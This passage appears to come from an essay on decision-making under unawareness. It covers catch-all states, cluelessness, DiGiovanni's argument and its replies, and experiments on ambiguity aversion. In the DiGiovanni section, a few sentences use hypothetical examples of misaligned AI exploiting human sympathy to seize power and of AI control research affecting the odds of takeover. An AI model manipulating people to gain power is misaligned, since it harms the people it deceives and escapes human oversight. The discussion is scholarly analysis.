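In both studies, someone had listed the possible outcomes in advance. The coin could land only heads or tails, and the tournament's organizers had to word each question precisely enough for judges to settle it with a yes or no. Radzvilas and colleagues note that uncertainty about which outcomes are possible would need "very different analyses", and suggest that imprecise methods might do well there.

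A relevant test would have to include events the players had not thought of. The simulated game could introduce a third result halfway through, without warning, and pay out on it. But the programmer would have to decide how often surprises occur and whether they are good or bad. If most were bad, the players who abstained would win, but that result would only reflect the programmer's assumption.

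A better test would use real surprises. Researchers could ask people an open question, such as what will cause the next long closure of a major port, and have them list their own answers. Each person would also divide a budget among precautions, some specific to one cause and some useful against many, and could keep part of it in reserve. Some people would have to give each answer a single probability, some could give ranges, and others would use past cases or a rule of thumb. The researchers would choose the questions before anyone knew the answers, so that they could not pick the disasters afterwards. Once enough ports had closed, they could count how often the true cause was missing from a person's list and compare how well each group's precautions had worked in those cases.

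## Can one extra state stand for everything not listed?

A Bayesian can complete any list of states by adding a catch-all state, "something not on the list". The omelette table would get a third column for an egg that is neither good nor rotten, and the cook could give that column a probability before she had ever thought of hard-boiled eggs. If this works, she never has to raise a probability from zero when something surprises her, and Savage's theory can cover large worlds as well as small ones.

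### Barnard's question

Savage defended the catch-all in the discussion of his 1959 London lecture, which Savage and colleagues published in 1962. The statistician George Barnard had pointed out that the probabilities of a set of hypotheses add up to one only if the set is complete. He thought it never is, because someone with more imagination or knowledge may always suggest another explanation. He therefore preferred to compare hypotheses by their likelihoods, where the likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the data if that hypothesis is true. A scientist can compare two likelihoods without any opinion about the hypotheses she has missed.

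Savage answered that we can always complete the list with "something else". He thought its probability was usually very small, though perhaps poorly defined. He admitted that the probability of a particular observation given "something else" would be "particularly vague", and called this an unpleasant reality. But he thought the method worked for anyone who could believe in good faith that "something else" was rather improbable.

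His example was the melting point of californium, a radioactive metal. Even a list of every possible temperature would be incomplete, because californium might turn directly into vapour, soften gradually like glass, or do something nobody has thought of. We can still use Bayes' theorem to calculate probabilities for the melting point on the assumption that there is one, without assigning a probability to there being none.

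Barnard asked how likely a penny is to land heads given the hypothesis "something else", and said that nobody knows. Lindley called this a red herring. He held that a probability always depends on the hypotheses suggested so far, and that if somebody has a brilliant new one tomorrow, "of course we bring it in". Maurice Bartlett objected that the new hypothesis would then have a prior probability of zero one day and a positive one the next. Lindley replied that it was never zero, but some number ε. Barnard observed that ε, which mathematicians use for tiny quantities, could be anything up to one, and that the choice of letter "has an emotional significance".

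Barnard also doubted that such probabilities are comparable. Suppose a scientist concludes that one penny has a 1/3 probability of being unbiased, and reaches the same figure for another penny after considering different alternatives. Barnard saw no reason why she should act the same way in both cases. Lindley would have bet at 2 to 1 on either. Barnard said this made sense only if Lindley knew that nothing was missing from the lists of alternatives. I. J. Good suggested a conditional bet.

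Lindley and Savage were right that the catch-all doesn't affect comparisons among the listed hypotheses. A conditional bet also avoids the problem, because the bettors can cancel it if none of the listed hypotheses is true. But people usually can't cancel an act that way. A firm that has built a furnace for melting californium has spent the money even if californium does not melt.

### When the small number grows

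The catch-all may not stay improbable. Suppose a statistician gives a probability of 0.98 to the hypothesis that a coin is fair and 0.02 to "something else". The coin then lands heads, tails, heads, tails, and so on for ten tosses. A fair coin produces this exact sequence with probability 1/1,024. If L is the probability of the sequence given "something else", then by Bayes' theorem

P(something else, given the tosses) = 0.02L / (0.02L + 0.98/1,024)

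If L is also 1/1,024, the probability of "something else" stays at 0.02. It rises to 0.17 if L is 0.01, and to 0.91 if L is 0.5. Savage's condition that "something else" be improbable may therefore hold before a surprise and fail after it, and without a value for L the person cannot tell whether it has failed.

A decision maker also needs a utility for the unlisted possibility. Suppose a doctor can prescribe a familiar drug, worth 50 units, or a new one. The results she has listed for the new drug are worth 60 on average. With probability ε it will do something she has not listed, worth u. The new drug is then worth (1 − ε) × 60 + ε × u, and the table gives this value for several choices of ε and u.

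| Probability of an unlisted result | u = 100 | u = 0 | u = −200 | u = −1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 60.4 | 59.4 | 57.4 | 49.4 |
| 0.05 | 62 | 57 | 47 | 7 |
| 0.2 | 68 | 48 | 8 | −152 |

She should prescribe the new drug wherever the figure is above 50, which is in half of the twelve cells.

But she may not need exact numbers. If she is confident that no result could be worse than 0, the new drug is better for any ε below 1/6. And if both drugs had the same unlisted effects with the same probability, she could ignore them, since they would add the same amount to both expected utilities. The catch-all causes trouble when the unlisted results could differ greatly between the acts and she cannot put a useful limit on how good or bad they might be.

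### Where the two numbers could come from

Karni and Vierø, who proposed reverse Bayesianism, published a theory in 2017 about people who know there may be consequences they cannot yet imagine. They add "none of the above" to the list of consequences. With two acts and two known consequences, this gives nine states, of which the person can fully describe only four.

We can still infer both numbers from her choices. Suppose the doctor is indifferent between a ticket that pays $100 if the new drug does something unlisted and a roulette ticket with a 5% chance of $100. Then ε is 0.05. If she also values the new drug at 47, we can solve 0.95 × 60 + 0.05u = 47 to get u = −200. A low u represents fear of the unknown, and a high u represents excitement about it. A doctor can satisfy the axioms with either attitude, so she can't use the theory to judge whether hers is reasonable.

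Statisticians can estimate ε from data when observations repeat. Biologists, for example, wanted to know how likely the next animal they caught was to belong to a new species. In 1953 Good published a rule that he credited to Alan Turing. The probability that the next observation is of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. If doctors have made 200 reports of a drug's side effects, and 14 kinds of side effect appear only once, the next report has about a 7% chance of describing a new kind.

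In a common Bayesian version, the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind is θ/(θ + n), where n is the number of observations so far and θ is a positive number that reflects how much variety the person expects. If θ is 10, the probability is 10% after 90 observations and 1% after 990. Neither rule requires the person to describe the unseen kinds. But both assume that the next observation will come from the same source as the earlier ones, and neither measures how harmful a new kind might be.

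Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, handle the unexpected without giving it a positive probability. Their agent has probabilities for several models of what causes what. If she observes something none of these models can explain, she switches to a fallback set of probabilities over other models. Their example is a story about a governor in colonial India who offered a bounty for dead cobras. People began to breed cobras for the money, many of the snakes escaped, and the city ended up with more cobras than before. None of the governor's models could explain this, so he had to adopt a new one.

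The fallback probabilities describe how the agent will react, and she need not be conscious of them. Before the surprise, she acts as if it could not happen, so she has no reason to take precautions against it. Someone with a catch-all state could take precautions. The agent may also never be surprised. In another of their examples, a tribe performs a ritual before dawn every day because its members believe the sun would not rise otherwise. They have never missed a day, so they have never seen anything to contradict the belief.

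### Out of sight

Savage relied on people's sense that "something else" was improbable. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published an experiment that casts doubt on that sense. They showed people a fault tree, a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. It had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". People estimated each branch's share of failures. Other groups saw a tree with three of the named branches missing, so those causes now belonged under "all other problems".

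| Branches missing from the tree | Share that "all other problems" should get | Share people gave it |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8% |
| Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 47% | 14% |
| Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 61% | 23% |

The middle column is the sum of the first group's 8% for other problems and the shares it gave to the missing branches. The groups with shorter trees moved less than a third of the probability they should have moved to other problems. Some of them may have counted a missing cause under a remaining branch, such as a faulty starter under battery problems, but that could hardly explain so large a gap. Experienced mechanics made a similar mistake. A person may feel sure that nothing important is missing from her list only because nothing else has come to mind.

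### Cluelessness

The catch-all is hardest to limit for someone who cares about all the consequences of her acts, however distant. In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves describes stopping to help an old lady across the road. This delays both people slightly, and then everyone they meet. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds changes which child they conceive. Everything that child does, along with its effects, is then partly a consequence of helping the old lady.

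These effects are unlikely to actually cancel out. If an act has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, their sum will typically be about 100 units from zero. But Greaves argues that they cancel in *expectation*. The agent has no more reason to expect the better child from helping than from not helping, so she should consider the two equally likely and decide by the effects she can foresee. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and regards it as harmless. In complex cluelessness, nobody thinks this appeal to indifference applies. Greaves considers that problem genuine, especially for effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible.

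Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, draws a more drastic conclusion. Tremlett and Aldred (2026), in *Announcing*, a call for replies to DiGiovanni, divide the argument into premises that amount to these:

- To prefer one act to another on impartial altruistic grounds, a person must have reason to think that its expected value is higher, in a broad sense. It is not enough that a rule of thumb favours it.
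- If her understanding of the consequences is too coarse, she should neither assign them precise expected values nor force herself to make a best guess.
- Our understanding of the total consequences of any act is that coarse, whether we use explicit models or informal judgement.

It follows that she has no impartial altruistic justification for preferring any act to any other. She may still have reasons of other kinds.

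*Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) gives the formal version. The altruist lists the hypotheses she knows of, adds a catch-all, and considers many ways of making each more detailed. She has a set of probability distributions over these detailed versions instead of a single distribution, and she ranks acts by Bewley's unanimity rule, without his preference for the status quo. DiGiovanni accepts that the limits of the set are arbitrary too, but considers such a set the least bad description of a vague state of mind.

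DiGiovanni makes the set very wide because of how people discover hypotheses. Suppose someone campaigns for the welfare of digital minds and then realizes that misaligned AI systems might exploit human sympathy to take power. She wonders whether this should make her more pessimistic about the possibilities she still hasn't thought of. To answer by Bayes' rule, she would need to know how likely she was to think of this danger given what those possibilities are. People who like to act may mostly think of reasons for acting, and friends, reading and chance also influence what people think of. The rules for unseen species don't help, because they assume that the same process produces both earlier and later discoveries.

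Dividing the future into exhaustive categories does not solve the problem either. The number of categories grows exponentially with the number of features she considers, so she can use only a few features, and each category then needs its own catch-all. DiGiovanni gives deliberately rough figures for research on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems in check even if they are misaligned. The research might cut two percentage points from the probability that such systems permanently take over, or add one, for example by making AI companies complacent.

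The doctor could often avoid this problem by setting a limit on how bad an unlisted result might be. An impartial altruist has no comparable limit, since the future of every sentient being may be at stake. DiGiovanni's argument is therefore a far bigger problem for her than for people with ordinary aims.

### Replies to DiGiovanni

Arepo, a commenter on Tremlett and Aldred's announcement, is content to give genuine unknowns an expected value of zero and revise it if something new comes to light. Arepo adds that precise probabilities work well in short-term decisions, and sees no difference in principle between those and long-term ones. DiGiovanni answers that there is no reason to pick one precise number over many others. Treating the unknowns as exactly balanced is also a strong assumption, because each discovery gives us some evidence about what else we may have missed.

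Another reply is to accept a range of probabilities but deny that it is so wide. Greaves and William MacAskill wrote in 2021 that no reasonable set of probabilities would include one implying that efforts to reduce AI risk save only 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni thinks they underestimate how badly such efforts could backfire.

The call for replies drew 76 essays. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reports that the three judges, including DiGiovanni, did not significantly change their minds and did not award a special prize of up to $50,000 for a breakthrough. Their verdict is weak evidence for the argument, since the judges had worked on cluelessness and one was defending his own position.

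Elliott Thornley won first prize with *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, which uses DiGiovanni's rule to argue against the conclusion. Suppose gift X is worth 100 if some claim is true and nothing otherwise, gift Y is worth 100 if it is false and nothing otherwise, and gift Z is worth 40 either way. If the claim's probability can be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, the rule cannot rank Z against either X or Y. But tossing a fair coin to choose between X and Y is worth 50 whatever the probability, so the altruist should prefer the coin toss to Z. More generally, under standard assumptions, if an act is not the best under any distribution in the set, some random mixture of other acts beats it under all of them. Thornley concludes that the altruist can rule out such acts and choose one that is uniquely best under at least one distribution.

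If she may randomize, this refutes the claim that she can never justify any preference, but it helps her much less with real decisions. Jesse Clifton, another judge, objected that an act can be the best under one distribution and terrible under another. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be such an act, if another distribution recommends leaving to campaign for a pause. It is also hard to tell which acts aren't best under any distribution. Thornley had proposed comparing an act with slight variations, such as giving a cent more or a cent less, but conceded in the comments that this test doesn't seem to rule anything out.

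In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, Magnus Vinding rejects DiGiovanni's rule, under which a single probability distribution that ranks the acts differently is enough to turn a clear preference into no preference. He suggests instead that justification comes in degrees. One possible measure divides the difference between the midpoints of the two acts' ranges of expected value by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. If one act's range is −2 to 10 and another's is −3 to 5, the midpoints are 4 and 1, the half-widths are 6 and 4, and the first act is better to degree 3/(6 + 4) = 0.3.

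Clifton replied that this measure violates independence, because adding the same background consequences to both acts can reverse their ranking. Vinding gave an example with four distributions, in which Z stands for the background.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Midpoint of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| A with Z | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
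| B with Z | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Including the background changes the higher-ranked act from A to B, although Z adds the same amount to both acts under each distribution. Vinding thinks this may be acceptable, since the background changes how good or bad the total outcomes could be. DiGiovanni raises the more damaging objection that an altruist who has no idea where the ranges end cannot locate their midpoints either.

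The essay that shared second prize with Vinding's defends a form of bracketing, the idea that people should base decisions on the consequences they are not clueless about. In this form, an altruist asks how an act affects each person, and prefers it if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. DiGiovanni found this promising but doubted that it would settle many choices. A donation to prevent malaria seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and the altruist remains clueless about the balance.

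Ben West, in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, suggests that people often have the relevant facts but have not combined them, and that a new argument gives them the result of a calculation they had not done. This fits the chess player's oversight better than it fits Newton's.

Jim Buhler's *The Train to Arbitraryland* imagines a button that would certainly make humanity vanish at once. One of its characters says such cases show that the most radical readings of DiGiovanni's thesis are implausible. Real choices are much less clear, so it is hard to say where understanding becomes too coarse. DiGiovanni's criterion is whether the margin of error could change the choice. By that criterion, the doctor can choose if every value of ε and u she takes seriously puts the new drug on the same side of 50. The altruist has to apply the same test without knowing which values to take seriously.

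## What people choose when probabilities or states are unknown

Ellsberg predicted that many people would break Savage's axioms when they did not know the odds, and experimenters have been testing that prediction since the 1960s. In the newest large test, *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) tested all the axioms together by reanalysing 154 people's choices from an earlier experiment.

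### Dividing money among three states

In each of 50 rounds, a person divided a budget among three accounts. Each account paid out in only one of three states, and the price of a token in each account changed from round to round. People knew that one state had a probability of 1/3, but not how the remaining 2/3 was split between the other two, as with black and white in Ellsberg's urn. Anyone who wanted to avoid ambiguity could buy equal numbers of tokens in the accounts for those two states and receive the same payout in either one.

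Dembo and colleagues measured consistency with a score between 0 and 1. Suppose a woman chooses portfolio A in one round, when portfolio B would have cost 95% of her budget, and chooses B in another round, when A would have cost 90%. No utility function fits both choices. If each budget had been just over 5% smaller, she could not have afforded B in the first round, and the conflict would disappear. Her score is therefore 0.95, so she may have wasted up to 5% of her money through inconsistency. A score for a particular theory shows how far the budgets must shrink before that theory can account for all 50 choices.

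| Theory | People scoring above 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, with a probability of 1/3 for each state | 28.6% |
| A weighted average of the best and worst cases | 39.6% |
| A probability of 1/3 for each state, without expected utility | 44.8% |
| Whichever of the previous two fits the person better | 50.0% |
| The broad class of theories that allow several priors | 68.2% |

The second row is a version of the Hurwicz rule. People in the third row assign a definite probability to every state and prefer better chances to worse ones, but need not rank portfolios by their average utility. The rise from 28.6% to 50.0% is only partly evidence for theories of ambiguity, because one of the two rival models still uses a single prior. The Hurwicz rule fitted 66 people better and the single-prior model fitted 69 better, with 19 ties.

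The broad class includes expected utility, so it had to score at least as well. To see whether its advantage was more than extra flexibility, Dembo and colleagues simulated people who treated the three states as equally likely and made random errors. Allowing several priors improved the scores of real people more than those of simulated people. Some individual cases were very clear. One person nearly always bought equal amounts in the two uncertain accounts, and scored 0.66 under expected utility and 0.93 in the broad class. Another always spent a third of the budget on each account, as an expected utility maximizer with a logarithmic utility function would, and scored 0.99.

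Most people avoided ambiguity only mildly. The best-fitting weight on the worst case was usually just above one half. A weight of 0.55, for example, gives the same choices as the maxmin rule with priors that give each uncertain state a probability between 0.30 and 0.37. The maxmin rule with every possible prior implies very different behavior, and it fitted the data badly.

Another 168 people had done the same task knowing that all three probabilities were 1/3. Their scores for expected utility were statistically indistinguishable from those of the 154 people who did not know. Many departures from the theory therefore have little to do with unknown probabilities. Only 20 of the 154 made choices that were perfectly consistent with any utility function. The other 134 each made at least one pair of directly conflicting choices, like the woman with portfolios A and B. Dembo and colleagues interpret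 these conflicts as failures of completeness, since someone who cannot rank A and B might choose either. But people also make mistakes, and the median number of conflicting pairs was four whether or not people knew the odds.

### How common is ambiguity aversion?

Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*, cite a survey of 39 experiments like Ellsberg's, in which slightly more than half of the subjects, on average, avoided ambiguity. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve (2012), in *How much ambiguity aversion?*, found much less of it. They replaced the balls with cards and varied the proportion of red ones, looking for two figures for each person:

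- r₁ is the chance of red at which she is indifferent between betting on red and betting on black.
- r₂ is the chance of red at which she is indifferent between betting on "black or white" and betting on "red or white".

The sure-thing principle requires r₁ and r₂ to be equal. If she also considers black and white equally likely, r₁ and r₂ are both 1/3. Someone who avoids ambiguity has an r₁ below 1/3 and an r₂ above it. For a maxmin chooser who considers every possible mixture, r₁ is 0 and r₂ is 1/2.

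Three questions placed each figure in one of eight ranges, which gives 64 combinations. About a third of the results fell in the four combinations in which both ranges border 1/3, compared with about 6% if answers were random. Binmore and colleagues designed the experiment to test how well the Hurwicz rule explains ambiguity aversion, and were surprised to find little support for it except with nearly equal weights. Their results fit a model in which people treat black and white as equally likely but sometimes stray from this, somewhat more often towards avoiding ambiguity than towards seeking it.

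One possible reason for the difference is suspicion. A subject who thinks the experimenter has stacked the deck against her is playing a game against an opponent, and avoiding the unknown colour can then be rational even by Savage's standards. Binmore and colleagues therefore had the experimenter count out the cards in front of the subjects and shuffle them by machine, and a subject then turned over the winning card. They tentatively credit these precautions with part of their result, but they did not run the experiment without them for comparison. Online subjects, who could not watch the cards being dealt, gave similar but much noisier answers. These subjects earned almost nothing, so they may have cared less.

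The other reason is that researchers count ambiguity aversion differently. Binmore and colleagues called a person strongly ambiguity averse only if she avoided the unknown colour in both comparisons. In the last version of their experiment, 73% of the results would have counted as strong ambiguity aversion if they had looked only at red against black, and 48% if they had looked only at the two-colour bets. The first figure is slightly above the 60–70% that other researchers commonly report. Much of the apparent disagreement may therefore disappear once experimenters use the same definition. A tendency that appears in only one comparison is also a poor guide to what people will do outside the laboratory.

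### Unknown odds or difficult odds?

People who avoid ambiguity may be reacting to something other than unknown probabilities. Halevy (2007), in *Ellsberg Revisited*, offered 142 people a bet on each of four urns, each holding ten red or black balls. They chose a colour to bet on, then named the lowest price at which they would sell the bet.

| Urn | Contents |
|---|---|
| 1 | five red balls and five black |
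| 2 | an unknown mixture |
| 3 | a number of red balls drawn by lot from 0 to 10 |
| 4 | all red or all black, with equal chances |

Urns 1, 3 and 4 all give a known 1/2 chance of winning, but urns 3 and 4 involve two stages of chance. Of the 28 people who set the same price for urns 1 and 2, 22 also set the same price for urns 1, 3 and 4, compared with one of the other 114 people.

This is evidence against the maxmin and Choquet theories in their usual form, which predict that someone who dislikes urn 2 will still value the other three equally. It also lets Savage's defenders argue that people may be making an arithmetic mistake, treating an unknown mixture as a two-stage lottery and failing to combine the stages. But Halevy counted prices as equal only if they matched exactly, so someone who named prices carelessly would tend to fail both tests, and carelessness could explain some of the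 connection.

Later experiments found a weaker link between being neutral towards ambiguity and correctly combining the two stages of a compound risk. Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido (2015), in *Experiments on compound risk in relation to simple risk and to ambiguity*, report that most of their ambiguity-neutral subjects did not combine the stages correctly. Almost a quarter of those who did combine them correctly were not neutral, and all of these were among the more mathematically sophisticated subjects. In *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016), most of the students and policy makers combined known chances correctly when the calculation was simple. Poor arithmetic therefore cannot fully explain why people are not neutral towards ambiguity.

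Kuzmics and colleagues looked for choices like Ellsberg's that theories of ambiguity cannot explain either. They offered 27 people a $10 prize for betting correctly on white, green or yellow. White came from an urn with 49 white balls and 51 red ones. Green and yellow came from an urn with 100 balls in unknown proportions. Each person would see two draws, with replacement, from the unknown urn before betting, and had to say in advance how she would bet after each possible result.

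The most popular plan, which 13 people chose, was to bet on green after two greens, on yellow after two yellows, and on white after one of each. After one of each, a better plan is to bet on whichever colour came first. Green followed by yellow is as likely as yellow followed by green, whatever the urn contains, so the order works like a fair coin. This bet then wins half the time, while a bet on white wins 49% of the time.

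Of the 27 people, 18 chose plans that none of the main theories of ambiguity allows, because another plan does better for every mixture of green and yellow. With so few subjects, the true share could be anywhere from 46% to 83%. Choosing white is also hard to defend as caution, since the better plan removes the ambiguity too. But the loss is only one percentage point, and many people would not notice that the order of the draws could be used like a coin flip.

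### When a new prize appears

Experimenters have also surprised people with outcomes they had not been told about. In *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events*, Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2025) tested reverse Bayesianism, the rule that a discovery should not change the ratios between the old probabilities. They had 344 students watch 20 draws from an urn with 24 balls worth 80 tokens and 36 worth 190, then estimate the share of each prize. The experimenters then revealed a hidden urn with 15 balls worth a new prize, emptied it into the first, and asked for new estimates. The true shares went from 40% and 60% to 32%, 48% and 20%, so the two old prizes stayed in a ratio of 2 to 3.

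Only 68 of the 343 students whose ratios could be compared, or about 20%, kept exactly the ratio they started with. In three of the four versions of the experiment, about as many of the others raised their ratio as lowered it. In the fourth, the ratio moved one way for 61 of 100 students and the other way for 29. This is a strict test, because rounding an estimate is enough to change the ratio. The rule therefore describes the group fairly well but most individuals only roughly.

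This was also an easy case for the rule. The students could see that nobody had removed any old balls, so counting the balls would give the same answer as the rule. The rule is more controversial when a discovery is also evidence about the old possibilities, as with the cinema whose dramas are always French. Becker and colleagues found that when the old arrangement might have been replaced altogether, people eventually abandoned their earlier beliefs for quite different ones.

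The experiment is also relevant to the proposal to add a catch-all state. The students' estimates did not have to add up to 100%, so they could have left some probability for a prize they had not seen. Before the surprise, 327 of the 344 students left none, including 182 of the 193 whom the experimenters had warned that new prizes might be added. But the experimenters had not asked them directly about unseen prizes.

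In a second experiment, Becker and colleagues had 174 students draw marbles from virtual urns and, after each draw, estimate the chance of any colour not yet seen. About a third still expected a new colour after 30 draws. When a third colour appeared, students kept the ratio between their estimates for the first two in 193 of 427 cases, or 45%. In 116 of these they had changed neither estimate, possibly because a button on the screen refilled their previous answers. They also gave the previously unseen colours more probability once one of them had a name, as people did with the causes of car trouble in the fault-tree experiment, though some increase is reasonable after drawing a marble of that colour.

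The students warned about new prizes were, if anything, optimistic. On average they wanted 135 to 138 tokens to give up a draw from the first urn, while students told there were only two prizes wanted about 110. Becker and colleagues conclude that hope outweighed fear, though they caution that people tend to ask high prices for uncertain prospects. The students also had little to fear, since a new prize could not cost them money they already had, so their optimism is weak evidence of how people would value an unlisted side effect of a drug.

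### Mistakes and considered choices

Savage would have regarded most of these violations as mistakes that people should correct once they notice them. Ellsberg thought some were choices made after careful thought. Counting violations cannot settle this, because a careless person and a thoughtful one may choose the same bet. Showing people the violation and letting them choose again helps more.

In 1968 the decision theorist Kenneth MacCrimmon reported interviews with business executives about choices that had violated Savage's axioms. Many of them came to accept the axioms. But an interviewer can easily influence people without meaning to, and in 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky used written arguments instead. They gave students arguments for and against the sure-thing principle, using problems like those of Allais and Ellsberg. Violations persisted even among students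 who had read a clear statement of the principle. This supports Ellsberg, since the argument that persuaded Savage to change his answer to Allais's bets did not persuade these students.

In 2022 the economists Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck published results more favourable to Savage. Their subjects first said which axioms they wanted their decisions to follow, then chose among lotteries with known odds. When a choice broke an axiom they had picked, they could change the choice, give up the axiom or leave the conflict alone. Many wanted to follow the axioms and revised their choices to fit, so their violations were mistakes by their own standards. Since the odds were known, the experiment does not show whether people would also want to correct a preference for known over unknown odds.

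Reconsidering the sure-thing principle also differs from reconsidering completeness. In the experiments on urns and budgets, people had to choose a bet, divide their money or name a price. Someone who had no opinion about the unknown colour could not say so, and might have treated black and white as equally likely only because she had to answer. To test completeness, an experimenter would have to let her postpone the choice or leave it to somebody else, and see whether she would pay to do so.
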